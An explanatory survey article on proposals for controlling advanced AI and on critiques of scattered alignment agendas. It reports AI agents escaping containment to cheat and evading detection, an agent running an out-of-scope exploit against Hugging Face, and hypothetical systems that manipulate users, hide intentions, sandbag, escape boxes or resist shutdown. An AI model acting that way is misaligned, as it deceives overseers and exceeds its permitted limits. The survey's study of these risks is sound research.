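# Combining Separate Proposals for Controlling Advanced AI into One Framework

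## The proposals and what combining them means

Researchers have proposed many ways to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) under human direction. Some change how developers train a system, others add a check on its work, and one of the best known avoids having the system pursue goals at all. Most of these proposals appeared separately, each with its own vocabulary and assumptions about what might go wrong. A newcomer who reads several of the papers can easily be unsure whether the proposals are rivals, stages of one plan, or the same idea under different names. Work on a "unified framework" tries to settle this, though people use that phrase for several quite different projects.

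### The control problem

The schemes address the same problem, which Paul Christiano, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, called "AI control" in a series of essays from the mid-2010s. *Scalable AI control* uses the term for the problem of making AI systems carry out people's wishes as well as the systems can. It also defines the problem more carefully. AI systems might be much better at pursuing other objectives than at serving human values, and the task is to keep that gap small. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, could create such a gap because it produces systems that pursue whatever the reward measures, and much of what people care about is hard to measure.

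Another of the essays, *The steering problem*, gives the example of a capable AI system that must run an academic conference. The organisers could try to write down exactly what makes a conference good, but their requirements are too numerous and varied. They could train the system to copy successful organisers, but then it would never do better than they do. Or they could have it maximise their satisfaction with the conference. Evaluating the conference thoroughly would take a lot of work, while a superficial evaluation would lead the system to optimise for superficial measures.

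Christiano wanted solutions that scale, meaning that they keep working as AI systems grow more capable, without needing a new insight at each step. Giving the user a button that controls the system's reward, for example, would work while the system is weak but would not scale. A highly capable AI party planner trained this way would produce plans that look good to the user, whether or not they are good, and might well find it easier to manipulate or threaten the user into pressing the button. Christiano also said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that if handing work to AI is far more efficient than anything else, it is not clear that anyone has a nice way to opt out. The worry has since become less hypothetical. In September 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio looked back, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, on several months in which AI agents had escaped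 their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated on goals that nobody had specified.

*Research directions in AI control*, an essay Christiano wrote with support from a 2015 grant programme, listed four lines of work. One was apprenticeship learning, in which a system learns by imitating people. Another was using human feedback efficiently, and *Efficient feedback* added that the expense of human involvement was already holding back experiments. The third was explaining human judgements and disagreements, because his preferred approach required people to understand an AI system's plans and beliefs, and nobody knew how to understand even other people in that way. The last was a "grab bag" of problems in designing feedback for reinforcement learning when the real objective is implicit. The list reflected his preference for "act-based" systems, which choose each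 action by roughly the rating a person would give it, over systems that work towards a long-run goal.

The term "AI control" was deliberately broad. Christiano complained in *The steering problem* that most safety research moves quickly from a broad, vague problem to a narrow, precise one, and that most of the opportunity for error is in that step. Each of the later proposals narrows the problem in this way, which is a fair reason to compare them. Since 2023 many researchers have also used the term more narrowly, for safeguards that limit the damage a model can do even if its aims differ from those of the people in charge. Only the broad sense covers all the proposals that people hope to unify.

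### How the proposals work

Reward modelling starts from the observation that people can often recognise good work they could not have produced. The family compares finished itineraries and marks the ones it prefers. A reward model learns to predict those marks, and its scores then serve as the reward for training the planner. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as learning what to achieve separately from learning how to achieve it. The first challenge it lists is the limited amount of feedback, which had also worried Christiano. Another is that the planner may find itineraries that the reward model overrates. The paper reproduces a result from Atari video games in which an agent trained against a fixed reward model earned more and more predicted reward while its real game score collapsed.

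The holiday planner could instead learn what the parents want by working with them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out this approach as a formal game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward. The reward depends on a quantity θ, which stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot begins with only a range of guesses, so the robot benefits from watching and asking questions, and the human benefits from teaching. A planner of this kind would notice the parents lingering over pictures of mountain huts and ask whether a grandmother with bad knees is coming too.

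The best way to teach a robot one's preferences is not always to do what one likes best. In the same paper's toy example, the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a human acting alone would make two staples. But a robot that takes this as a sign of a real preference will make 90 more staples, worth 45.9, instead of 50 of each, worth 50. The human does better by making one of each, which gives up 0.02 but shows the robot that the human is nearly indifferent. This calculation assumes that the human and robot have agreed beforehand on how to interpret each other's actions, which real families and planners have not done.

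Both methods need people whose judgements or behaviour reveal what a good result is, but there are tasks that one person can neither perform nor properly judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the examples of setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. A holiday can also become too complex to judge, for example if it turns into a year-long trip round the world with four hundred bookings and insurance terms in nine languages. The problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback on work that people cannot easily check unaided is now called *scalable oversight*.

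Leike and colleagues' answer is to apply reward modelling recursively. The family first trains modest helpers, such as one to summarise insurance terms and one to check connection times. It uses their reports to rate whole itineraries, and those ratings train a stronger planner, which can in turn help to judge something harder. Their own example is a fantasy novel, with helpers that summarise the plot and check the grammar. The recursion works only if each helping task is easier than the task it helps to judge. The set of checks must also be complete, because the new system may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. Leike and colleagues say it is an open question whether small mistakes by the helpers grow into large ones further up the chain.

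Amplification builds the training signal by dividing up questions. Someone asks where the family should go. A person breaks this into easier questions (which weeks is everyone free, what does each region cost in those weeks, whose passport has expired), gives each to a copy of the current model, and combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. The person can answer questions better with copies of the improved model, and the cycle repeats. If all goes well, the final model approximates an enormous team of copies of that person. Leike and colleagues regard their recursive scheme as an instance of amplification, with reward modelling in place of imitation.

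Christiano and colleagues tried amplification on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. It learned them almost as quickly as ordinary training on the correct answers did. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved questions. But a hand-written program stood in for the person, so the experiment gives evidence that the training is stable but doesn't test whether people can divide real problems in this way.

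Debate replaces the helpful copies with opponents. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and only the winner gets the reward. In an example about where to go on holiday, one system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow the single line of argument that the two opponents think decisive, rather than survey every consideration about every destination. The method depends on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

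There is a theoretical reason to hope for a lot from debate. A fast algorithm that merely checks proposed answers can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. If the same algorithm judges a debate between perfect players, it can handle everything in PSPACE, the problems solvable with a modest amount of memory however long they take. These include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Irving and colleagues stress that this is an analogy. In their one experiment, two programs argued about the identity of a handwritten digit before an image classifier that saw only the few pixels they revealed. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. No people acted as judges, so the experiment did not test the hypothesis about lies and human judges.

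Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed market making in 2020. In this method, only one side argues. A predictor estimates how confident the traveller will end up being that Bali is the right choice, and an adversary earns reward for showing the traveller arguments that shift the estimate. Training should settle when the adversary can find no further argument that would change the estimate, much as a market price settles once it reflects what the traders know. The estimate then represents the opinion the traveller would hold after hearing every argument that matters. A misleading argument can also shift the traveller's opinion, so the method depends on the adversary having a reason to rebut it afterwards.

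Most of this effort goes into getting the training signal right, which can blur two questions that *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) separates. *Outer alignment* is whether people would like the result if a model pursued what the training rewards. *Inner alignment* is whether the model actually pursues that objective. A reward model that overrates glossy hotels is a failure of outer alignment. If the reward model is perfect but the planner has learned to favour whichever resorts the parents clicked on last, because that happened to earn the same reward in training, the failure is one of inner alignment. The inner alignment failure that worries researchers most is a model that behaves well in training only to get through it. Hubinger complained in 2020 that most of the literature attended to outer alignment at the expense of inner alignment.

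Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, addresses the second question most directly. Researchers would examine the planner's internal computations rather than judge it by its itineraries. They might look for signs that it keeps track of whether anyone is checking. If they find a problem before deployment, they can discard the model and start again. Hubinger thought such a check could plausibly catch a planner that had picked up the wrong goal by accident. He doubted that it would catch one that was actively hiding its aims, and suspected that the inspection would have to be part of training itself. His list also includes a more radical use of the same tools, microscope AI, in which people extract what a model has learned and never let the model act.

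Bengio's Scientist AI goes further in that direction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system that explains the world and estimates probabilities but has no goals. It would serve as a tool for scientists, a guardrail on other AI systems, and an aid in building safer successors. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more definite design, which would record most text as evidence that somebody said something. If a resort's website puts the beach five minutes away, the data record that the website made this claim and leave the actual distance open. Training rewards the predictor for explaining a fixed body of data well, and never for the consequences of its answers. Asked about the passport, it gives the probability that the passport arrives by July, with no stake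 in whether the family travels. As a guardrail, it would estimate how much a proposed booking raises the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, and separate code would block the booking if the increase passed a set threshold.

The 2026 paper proves that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, a pattern that is rare among possible predictors and that nothing in the training favours. The proof depends heavily on its assumptions, and the step that turns raw text into labelled evidence so far has a list of requirements but no algorithm. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports another criticism, that the approach may arrive too late to matter given how fast the leading systems are advancing and how much is being spent on them.

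### Five meanings of a unified framework

Combining these proposals can mean describing them in common terms, evaluating them by common criteria, drawing up a common list of subproblems, merging or layering them in one system, or making a single safety argument. Achieving one of these does not guarantee the others. For example, two methods can fit the same notation but be impossible to run together, and engineers can layer protections without anyone being able to tell how safe the combination is.

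Describing every proposal in one common language makes it easier to see where they differ. Reward modelling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for example, both have a machine learn a person's preferences, and working out the difference from the original papers alone takes some effort. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses graphs as the common language, showing what each system decides, knows and gets rewarded for.

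Choosing between proposals requires a scorecard, a fixed set of questions to ask about each one, such as the four on alignment and cost that Hubinger applied to his eleven proposals. A reader can then rank the options, or at least notice when a proposal's inventors never addressed a question on which its rivals did well. The scores still depend on which version of a proposal is assessed, and Hubinger warned that the creators might not endorse the versions he used.

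A common list of subproblems is more useful to someone deciding what to work on. If reward modelling, amplification and debate are all short of human judgements, a cheaper way to collect them helps all three, and a funder can pay for it without having to predict which proposal will succeed. Christiano was lukewarm about choosing research by subproblem. In *Scalable AI control*, he objected that it relies heavily on one's long-term vision of how AI will become safe, and that researchers who reject the vision have no shared way to settle the disagreement. The objection is weaker for problems that arise under several visions, which is the best reason to draw the list from many proposals.

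The remaining two meanings, merging and layering, involve building or proving something. Merging makes one training method out of several. Christiano's later agenda was already a merger, according to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary that he endorsed as reasonable. Amplification supplies the capability, while human approval, questions about the system's reasoning and random audits are meant to keep it honest. The FAQ calls it a common misconception that amplification alone is enough. Layering keeps the methods separate and puts several around one system, so that the system stays safe even if some of them fail. This approach is known as defence in depth. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI this way, as one component whose predictions feed into independent verification and operational controls. Our family might have a planner trained by reward modelling, a debate over any itinerary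 above a certain price, and a guardrail on payments. A merged or layered design gives readers a definite system to test, including for faults that appear only when its parts interact.

A single safety argument, or safety case, would set out why the whole system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Readers could trace what has to be true for the conclusion to hold and find any gaps between one part's guarantee and the next. These gaps are easy to miss when each proposal is defended separately. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary from the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, states that the proof covers only hidden goals in the predictor, and not deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on top of the predictor. A family relying on the guardrail would therefore need further arguments,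 beginning with one that the booking software cannot pay for anything before the guardrail has responded.

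## Criticisms of scattered research agendas

The case for combining proposals depends on what is wrong with keeping them separate, and critics of the field disagree about that. Some think most of the agendas miss the real problem, in which case a framework that combined them would miss it too. Others think researchers mean different things by "alignment", that communities hardly work together, or that nobody keeps track of what has already failed. These complaints need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

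### Plans that avoid the central difficulty

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reviewed about a dozen research plans and argued that most of them would fail for the same reason. He expects that at some point a system's abilities will extend far beyond the situations it was trained on, but its good behaviour will not. He calls this the "sharp left turn". He argues that nearly everything in the world teaches a system how to get results, because bad methods fail everywhere, but very little teaches it which results to want. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet once people could reason in general terms, they invented birth control. Much of what they have learned since then is stored in culture and textbooks rather than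 in genes, so natural selection cannot act on it.

One of Soares's cases is truthful AI, which he associates with the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. If developers could train a system to be truthful, they could ask it whether it was plotting anything and how to fix the fault. Soares replies that this helps only if truthfulness survives the left turn better than other traits do, and he sees no argument that it would. He compares truthfulness with the goal of turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Nobody knows how to make a highly capable system keep even that goal, although diamond is simply carbon atoms bonded in a tetrahedral lattice. Truth is much harder to define, because someone has to decide which ways of translating the machine's concepts into human ones count as manipulation, and what the machine may honestly leave out. The plan therefore assumes that developers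 can already give a very capable system a chosen goal and make it keep that goal, which is the problem that most needs solving.

Cotton-Barratt replied in a comment on Soares's post that he and his co-authors had never offered truthful AI as a solution to the hard part. He hoped that norms of truthfulness would help society deal with such problems, and that the work would attract people who would not otherwise think about alignment. He also said that he could not yet see the hard part clearly, and that working on it directly too early might well produce work that missed the point. He preferred to build up knowledge around the problem until it could be solved, an approach he compared to the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck's "rising sea".

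The plan for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is harder to criticise. Alongside the main model, developers train a reporter that answers questions about what the model knows, including things that its output does not reveal. In Soares's version, the reporter warns when the model begins to contemplate deception, and an adversary then provokes the bad behaviour so that training can correct it. Soares objects that new abilities may come from somewhere other than gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network in small steps during training, in which case further steps may not correct the fault quickly enough. He also objects that the model may develop concepts that the reporter can't interpret. He compares this to someone who decodes the visual cortex and follows its evolution from early mammals to primates, but can't interpret what the brains are doing once the animals start doing topology.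 If the reporter does keep up, it will have become a very capable system itself, and developers will need to ensure that it answers honestly.

Researchers who work on ELK found this criticism too vague to use. They instead write down specific ways in which abilities might generalise far beyond training, such as a causal model of the world that holds everywhere, longer chains of valid deduction, or trial and error that continues after deployment. They then check whether a proposed solution would generalise along with each one, and add any gap to their list of problems. So far they had found real difficulties, but none that ruled out the approach. They also rejected the brain-scanning picture. In their account, the reporter changes together with the model, and the task is to find a good reporter after one small step of training, given a good one before it. This is a fair answer to the worry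 about alien concepts if those concepts arrive through training steps, but it is less of an answer to the worry about abilities that arrive some other way.

The defenders did not fully agree on whether the left turn is a problem for ELK. One said the criticism had the wrong target, because ELK is an ingredient for outer alignment and the left turn is mostly a problem of inner alignment. Another thought the left turn could affect ELK if a reporter stopped generalising from questions people can check to questions they cannot.

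The underlying dispute was about method. A critic of the ELK team objected that demanding concrete examples assumes the problem is easy to state, when stating it may be the hardest part. The team answered that existing strategies fail in much more basic ways, so nobody has a pattern of failures from which to infer a left turn. Two researchers whose views Soares had paraphrased questioned the premise. One gave Soares's picture a credence of about 20%, and the other thought the left turn unlikely and preferred to work on the futures he expected.

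Much therefore depends on a forecast, and Soares warns that he does not expect much more evidence before it is too late. Recent events bear on part of that forecast. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes an agent that took part in the attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The agent noted that the exploit was outside the intended scope but went ahead because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. It could work out what people wanted without acting on it, which is the gap Soares worries about. His case against most of the plans depends on that gap opening suddenly and everywhere at once, which is a separate question.

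### Tractable problems and important ones

Soares roughly counted about three approaches that MIRI supported, and one or two others, that seemed to him to attack the hard problem, and at least nine that assumed it away or tried to avoid it. One of those he thought attacked it was John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the hypothesis that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so that people could find those concepts even in an alien mind. In December 2024 Wentworth published an explanation of why so few people do this kind of work.

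In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) argues that the field fills up with researchers who can show results, whether or not their problems matter. He likens them to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on ELK, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves into technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, produces some toy results, and keeps his enthusiasm and funding. AI companies add another selection effect. A chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI, when choosing between two safety thinkers' theories, will tend to adopt the one that leaves more room for racing.

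Selection is only part of Wentworth's explanation. Another newcomer, Carol, starts on ELK and notices that a system might tamper with its sensors so thoroughly that nobody could detect the fault. She sees no way into the problem, so she turns to something easier and justifies the switch afterwards. Wentworth blames recruitment through effective altruism student clubs, which he thinks brings in ordinary science undergraduates who lack the background to see a way in. He would recruit people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist and let them form a community mostly separate from the current field.

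The essay assumes that the field is searching under the streetlight, working on easy problems rather than important ones, and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. Readers who reject that claim are therefore given an explanation for something they don't believe is happening. A later reviewer on the forum where it appeared argued that much of what the essay calls streetlighting is researchers rightly prioritising tractable problems, and that Wentworth had some checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of people in a well-known training programme. Another reviewer found the account of flinching insightful but thought that people with good research taste can do excellent work by following their curiosity, without aiming at "the problem".

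The selection story is plausible for any field whose funders can see output more easily than importance. But it does not identify which problems are unimportant, and Wentworth himself says that the easy things might turn out to be the right ones. For example, the handwritten-digit experiment on debate looks very much like one of Bob's toy results. Whether it was progress depends on whether debate works with human judges, and nobody can infer that from how easily the work attracted money.

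### One word for several goals

In *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) deny that there is a single alignment problem, whereas Soares and Wentworth both write as if there were one that researchers either face or avoid. Jha and colleagues point out that calling something aligned requires saying what is being aligned and with what, and they find three common answers in the machine-learning literature.

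| Concept | What people want to align | With what | How a holiday planner could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Measurable behaviour on particular tasks | The developer's intentions | It books the wrong week |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems as people actually use them in society | Some outside standard of what is good | It sends every family to the same overrun village |
| Takeover avoidance | What a very advanced system optimises for | Targets that do not involve seizing control | It hides its aims until nobody can stop it |

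The same technique can appear under more than one concept. OpenAI, for example, used reward modelling to make its InstructGPT language model more truthful, less toxic and more helpful, which counts as work on task reliability, while Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling for far more capable systems.

Jha and colleagues' main example of a conflict is reducing hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with apparent confidence. This is good for social judiciousness because people would encounter less misinformation, but it also makes models more competent. Someone worried about takeover may object that a model that understands its own situation more accurately is better able to scheme against its overseers, or to underperform deliberately when they test it. Training a model so that its written reasoning contains nothing objectionable raises a similar problem,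 since users see cleaner text but the model may learn to hide its intentions. The conflict over hallucinations is still a conjecture. Jha and colleagues list the size of the effect as a question for future experiments, and it could be negligible.

They make five recommendations. Researchers should separate their policy aims from the model properties they study. For example, someone who fears that people will gradually lose influence to AI might want chatbots to contradict users' delusions, or might fear the power this gives the chatbots' developers. Researchers should say openly when they disagree about method, such as how much speculation is acceptable. Authors should state what they are aligning and with what, and conferences should create separate tracks and reviewer pools for the different kinds of alignment. Experimental papers should use qualified terms, such as "preference alignment"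 for work on the preference-like states of present models. Finally, researchers should explain the differences to policymakers. The EU's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent, but its discussion of audits does not distinguish checks for demographic bias from checks for the ability to self-replicate.

One reply is that the goals mostly agree in practice. Jha and colleagues accept that filtering harmful material out of training data and having outsiders evaluate models can both serve several goals, but they argue that no single ideal can unify the three concepts because an intervention may advance one and set back another. This goes too far, because conflicting goals can still be part of one overall judgment. A car buyer who wants both safety and low fuel consumption can decide which car is better overall, even though extra steel helps with one and hurts the other. The conflict does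 rule out a framework that gives each proposal a single "alignment" score without specifying the weight of each part.

Großmann thinks that even a single concept may lack a fixed target. People's values differ, conflict and change over time, and AI systems may also change them, so that a system helps shape the standard by which people later judge it. He also argues that individually well-aligned systems can be harmful collectively. One answer is to align AI with principles produced by a fair process, which avoids having to find the one correct set of values. Großmann considers this more plausible but says the difficulty then becomes defining a fair process. His objection is weaker against narrow targets, such as a list of actions that an agent may take, which he agrees people can specify. It partly applies to debate and amplification, since both aim at what a human judge would conclude with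 enough help, which depends on the judge.

### Communities that work apart

Different goals would matter less if people who hold them regularly worked together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often safety and ethics researchers do. By "safety" they mean research on robustness, deceptive behaviour and long-term catastrophic risk, and by "ethics" research on fairness, accountability and the current social effects of AI. They gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched any of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant matches, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Of these papers, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both.

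Roytburg and Miller's main measurements come from a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers, with a link between any two who had written one together. In this network, 83.1% of the links joined authors in the same category. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected within five links, compared with 21.5% when the researchers randomly shuffled the category labels. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two communities.

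Most of the concentration in that last figure comes from the ordinary structure of co-authorship, where a few prolific people link everyone else. With shuffled labels, the same 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths. The two camps are also not entirely closed, because 51% of the authors in the network matched terms from both lists. The statistical tests do support a real tendency to collaborate within one's own group, but the size of the gap depends a good deal on the choice of keywords and on how one treats authors who matched both lists.

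Roytburg and Miller's study has further limits for anyone who wants to combine technical proposals. It leaves out journals, preprints and work from before 2020, so its data do not include Christiano's essays or the original papers on debate and amplification. It also treats safety as one community, so it does not show whether debate researchers ever write papers with interpretability researchers.

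Roytburg and Miller suggest three ways to close the gap. Researchers could build shared benchmarks, such as one that requires a model to both resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and treat groups fairly. Conferences could run joint tracks with mixed review panels. Each side could also borrow the other's methods. Interpretability could help in audits for bias, and participatory design, in which affected people help shape a system, could help define the values that scalable oversight should serve.

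Jha and colleagues call these suggestions premature. They argue that counting collaborations cannot show whether the two groups' goals conflict, and they recommend separate reviewer pools, which is nearly the opposite of mixed panels. Each side has a point, but about different kinds of paper. A specialist pool is more likely to catch a technical error in a proof about debate, while a mixed panel is more likely to notice that a new training method makes a model safer by one standard and worse by another, as in the hallucination example.

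### No common record

Some effort is wasted because the field has no agreed place where researchers can look up which ideas people have tried, under what names, and why they stopped. When Soares tried to assess Stuart Armstrong's work on "value extrapolation", he had to recall that Armstrong had earlier called the problem "model splintering", and he still wasn't sure he understood the proposal. A commenter on Soares's post had designed an agent with a proof that, with one parameter set high enough, it would not try to kill everyone, though the proof made strong assumptions and the design was far too slow to run. The commenter complained that nobody had even bothered to reject the idea, which was missing from Soares's post, a prominent reading list, and Hubinger's overview of eleven proposals.

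Researchers can also abandon a direction because of its reputation. According to a comment on *The Field of AI Alignment*, MIRI pioneered agent foundations, which seeks a mathematical theory of goal-directed systems. When MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of that kind was hopeless. An institute's loss of confidence is some evidence, but a list of the approaches it tried and where each one failed would be more useful. Similarly, in Wentworth's story, Alice understands much better why ELK is hard after working on it for months, but the next newcomer has no easy way to learn this from her.

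The reply is that good records take a lot of time to produce. Soares sent some of his imagined dialogues to the people concerned, which badly delayed publication. He rewrote one section with Armstrong and a colleague using their actual words, and decided that doing the same for everyone would not be worth the time. Comment threads already supply some corrections, and several of the researchers he had described corrected his post this way. But few of the people who later repeat the original claim will see a correction halfway down a long thread. A short entry that gives a proposal's assumptions, its former names and the reason work on it stopped would take far less time to write than a fair summary of someone's whole outlook.

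### The case for many agendas

Nobody yet knows which picture of advanced AI is right, and pursuing rival agendas is a sensible way to find out, so these criticisms don't show that the field should agree on one plan. Even Soares, who thinks most current work is beside the point, says he would think the odds might be favourable if there were a hundred fairly uncorrelated agendas, each as unlikely to succeed as natural abstractions. He also welcomes people who try to get round the hard problem, so long as others work on it directly.

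The history of AI gives a reason not to settle on a framework too early, and one reply to Wentworth drew on it. For years many specialists in language and vision dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching that did not address the real problem of meaning. Much of the research on neural networks turned out to be useless for general AI, and the field at first paid little attention to several of the papers that now look most important, including early work on how performance improves as networks grow. A common framework drawn up by the leading specialists of the time would probably have had no category for making networks bigger. A framework for AI safety could do similar damage by restricting research to what today's vocabulary can describe. Jha and colleagues ask readers not to treat even their own three concepts as fixed.

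The first of two good objections to pursuing many separate research agendas is that it may take too long. A young science can usually let people study whatever yields results and see what accumulates. A participant in the same discussion accepted this in general but thought advanced AI was an exception, because the deadline may be short and the solution may need ideas about minds that nobody has had yet.

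The other objection is that many agendas may not be independent of one another. Several of the plans that Soares rejects assume that new abilities arrive gradually through training. If that is false, they all fail, even though their methods differ. Wentworth's selection effect would make such overlaps more common, since it favours work that produces quick results. This is partly why he wants a separate community for the people he hopes to recruit. Having several agendas protects against failure only if they would fail for different reasons. A funder who wants real plurality would therefore do better to count the different assumptions that projects depend on than the projects themselves.

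### Rivals, complements and different questions

Before trying to combine two proposals, it helps to write down which system each would make safe, by what standard, and against which threat. If the answers differ, as they do for debate and an audit for demographic bias, the proposals address different questions. Success with one is little evidence of success with the other, although it is still worth checking for side effects of the kind seen with hallucination. Truthful AI, as Cotton-Barratt described it, and the search for a way to hold a very capable system to a goal also address different questions, which is why he could agree with much of what Soares said and continue his own work.

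One way to tell whether two proposals complement each other or compete is to suppose that the first works exactly as its inventors hope and see what the second would still add. Debate and interpretability are complements. If debate gave perfect feedback on every answer, inner alignment would still be a problem, and interpretability could help with that. If interpretability worked perfectly, it would show developers that a model had the wrong goal, but they would still need good feedback to train a better one. Amplification would add much less to a perfect debate, because both are methods of scalable oversight. Recursive reward modelling is a third such method, and the three compete for that role, at least in their original versions, though each may suit some tasks better than others.

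Even proposals that complement each other compete for researchers and money, so the test cannot settle what to fund. Its result also depends on disputed assumptions. If Soares is right that an AI's abilities will outgrow any alignment that training has instilled, debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling could all fail at once, and finding out whether he is right would matter much more than choosing between them.

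## Making an inventory of the proposals

The first step in sorting proposals into rivals and complements is to list them. The most thorough public list is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) by Arb Research, a small research consultancy that surveys the field every year. It covers about 70 research agendas and links to about 800 papers and posts. The reviewers call it shallow because they are not specialists in most of the work and spent only about two hours on each entry.

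### How the shallow review works

The review covers the year to 30 November 2025. The reviewers gathered every paper on the preprint server arXiv whose title or abstract contained "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability", and every paper by about 120 safety researchers. They added all the posts on the Alignment Forum, a specialist website, and links from newsletters, conference pages and Twitter. They first sorted the more than 3,000 candidates with a language model, but it systematically left things out, so they went through the links again by hand and reclassified them. They then asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts closest to their expertise.

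Some errors remained after all this. A commenter from AE Studio, which has its own entry, reported that the entry gave invented titles to three real works and cited a nonexistent critique.

The review's basic unit is the agenda, which the reviewers define loosely. Papers may belong to one agenda because they share a method or an aim, or because the same people keep working together. Agendas range from Anthropic's tightly organised work on the internal circuits of language models to "iterative alignment", the routine adjustment of models by training them on feedback, which occupies more than 500 people and has no leader. The reviewers arrange the agendas in a tree, but the same work can appear in several places. For example, a 2025 paper that sketches a safety case based on debate appears under three agendas.

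A full entry has a one-sentence summary and a "theory of change", which explains how the work is supposed to make AI safer. It also lists some researchers, the funders, an estimate of full-time staff, published criticisms and the year's outputs. Two more labels come from a scheme by the researcher Richard Ngo. One describes the approach: engineering, studying behaviour, studying a model's internal workings, or mathematics and philosophy, which the reviewers added. The other, the "target case", describes how hard a version of the alignment problem the agenda is aimed at. In the worst case, AI systems commonly seek power, hide messages in their outputs and coordinate in unexpected ways.

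The debate entry's theory of change lists helping human supervisors and searching for hidden failures among steps that are "necessary but probably not sufficient for safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The approach combines engineering with the study of internal workings and targets the worst case. The entry lists six outputs, including *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* by Salman Rahman and colleagues, and one critique, from 2022. Neither amplification nor recursive reward modelling has its own entry. Both ideas continue in later work on scalable oversight, but a newcomer who searched the list for those names might conclude that they had been abandoned.

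The review puts agendas with no public output that year at the bottom of its list and those known to be inactive in a "Graveyard". This partly makes up for the field's lack of a common record, although the Graveyard includes hardly any explanation of why agendas became inactive.

Comparing the number of links in each edition of the review is a risky way to measure the field's growth. The count rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but the reviewers estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year, and they say that they also searched harder.

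### Agendas against standing problems

For most agendas, the reviewers also guessed which of thirteen standing problems the work would help with if it succeeded. The problems come from *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), which the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, wrote to show how his own plan would deal with each one. His plan relies on mathematical proof that an AI system's proposals meet a formal safety specification. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's website, gives the number of agendas for each problem. A "pivotal process" in the table is a course of action that would be enough to prevent an AI catastrophe.

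| Standing problem | What could go wrong | Agendas |
|---|---|---|
| Goals misgeneralise | A goal learned in training produces unintended behaviour in new situations | 29 |
| Superintelligence can fool human supervisors | It deceives or manipulates the people overseeing it | 26 |
| Value is fragile and hard to specify | Small errors in describing what people want have terrible results | 24 |
| Superintelligence can hack software supervisors | It exploits flaws in the programs that monitor it | 13 |
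| Instrumental convergence | Systems with very different goals all seek resources and self-preservation | 8 |
| A boxed system might escape | It gets out through hidden messages or by tricking people | 8 |
| Corrigibility is anti-natural | A system with a goal has reasons to resist shutdown or correction | 6 |
| Pivotal processes should be fair | The arrival of advanced AI concentrates power or harms some citizens | 4 |
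| Humans cannot join a "values handshake" | People are too limited to bargain with superintelligent systems | 3 |
| Humanlike minds are not necessarily safe | An AI that resembles people shares their capacity for harm | 3 |
| Someone else deploys first | A competitor releases an unsafe system | 3 |
| Pivotal processes require dangerous capabilities | Whatever could prevent a catastrophe could also cause one | 1 |
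| Pivotal processes require incomprehensible plans | Nobody can check the plan before carrying it out | 0 |

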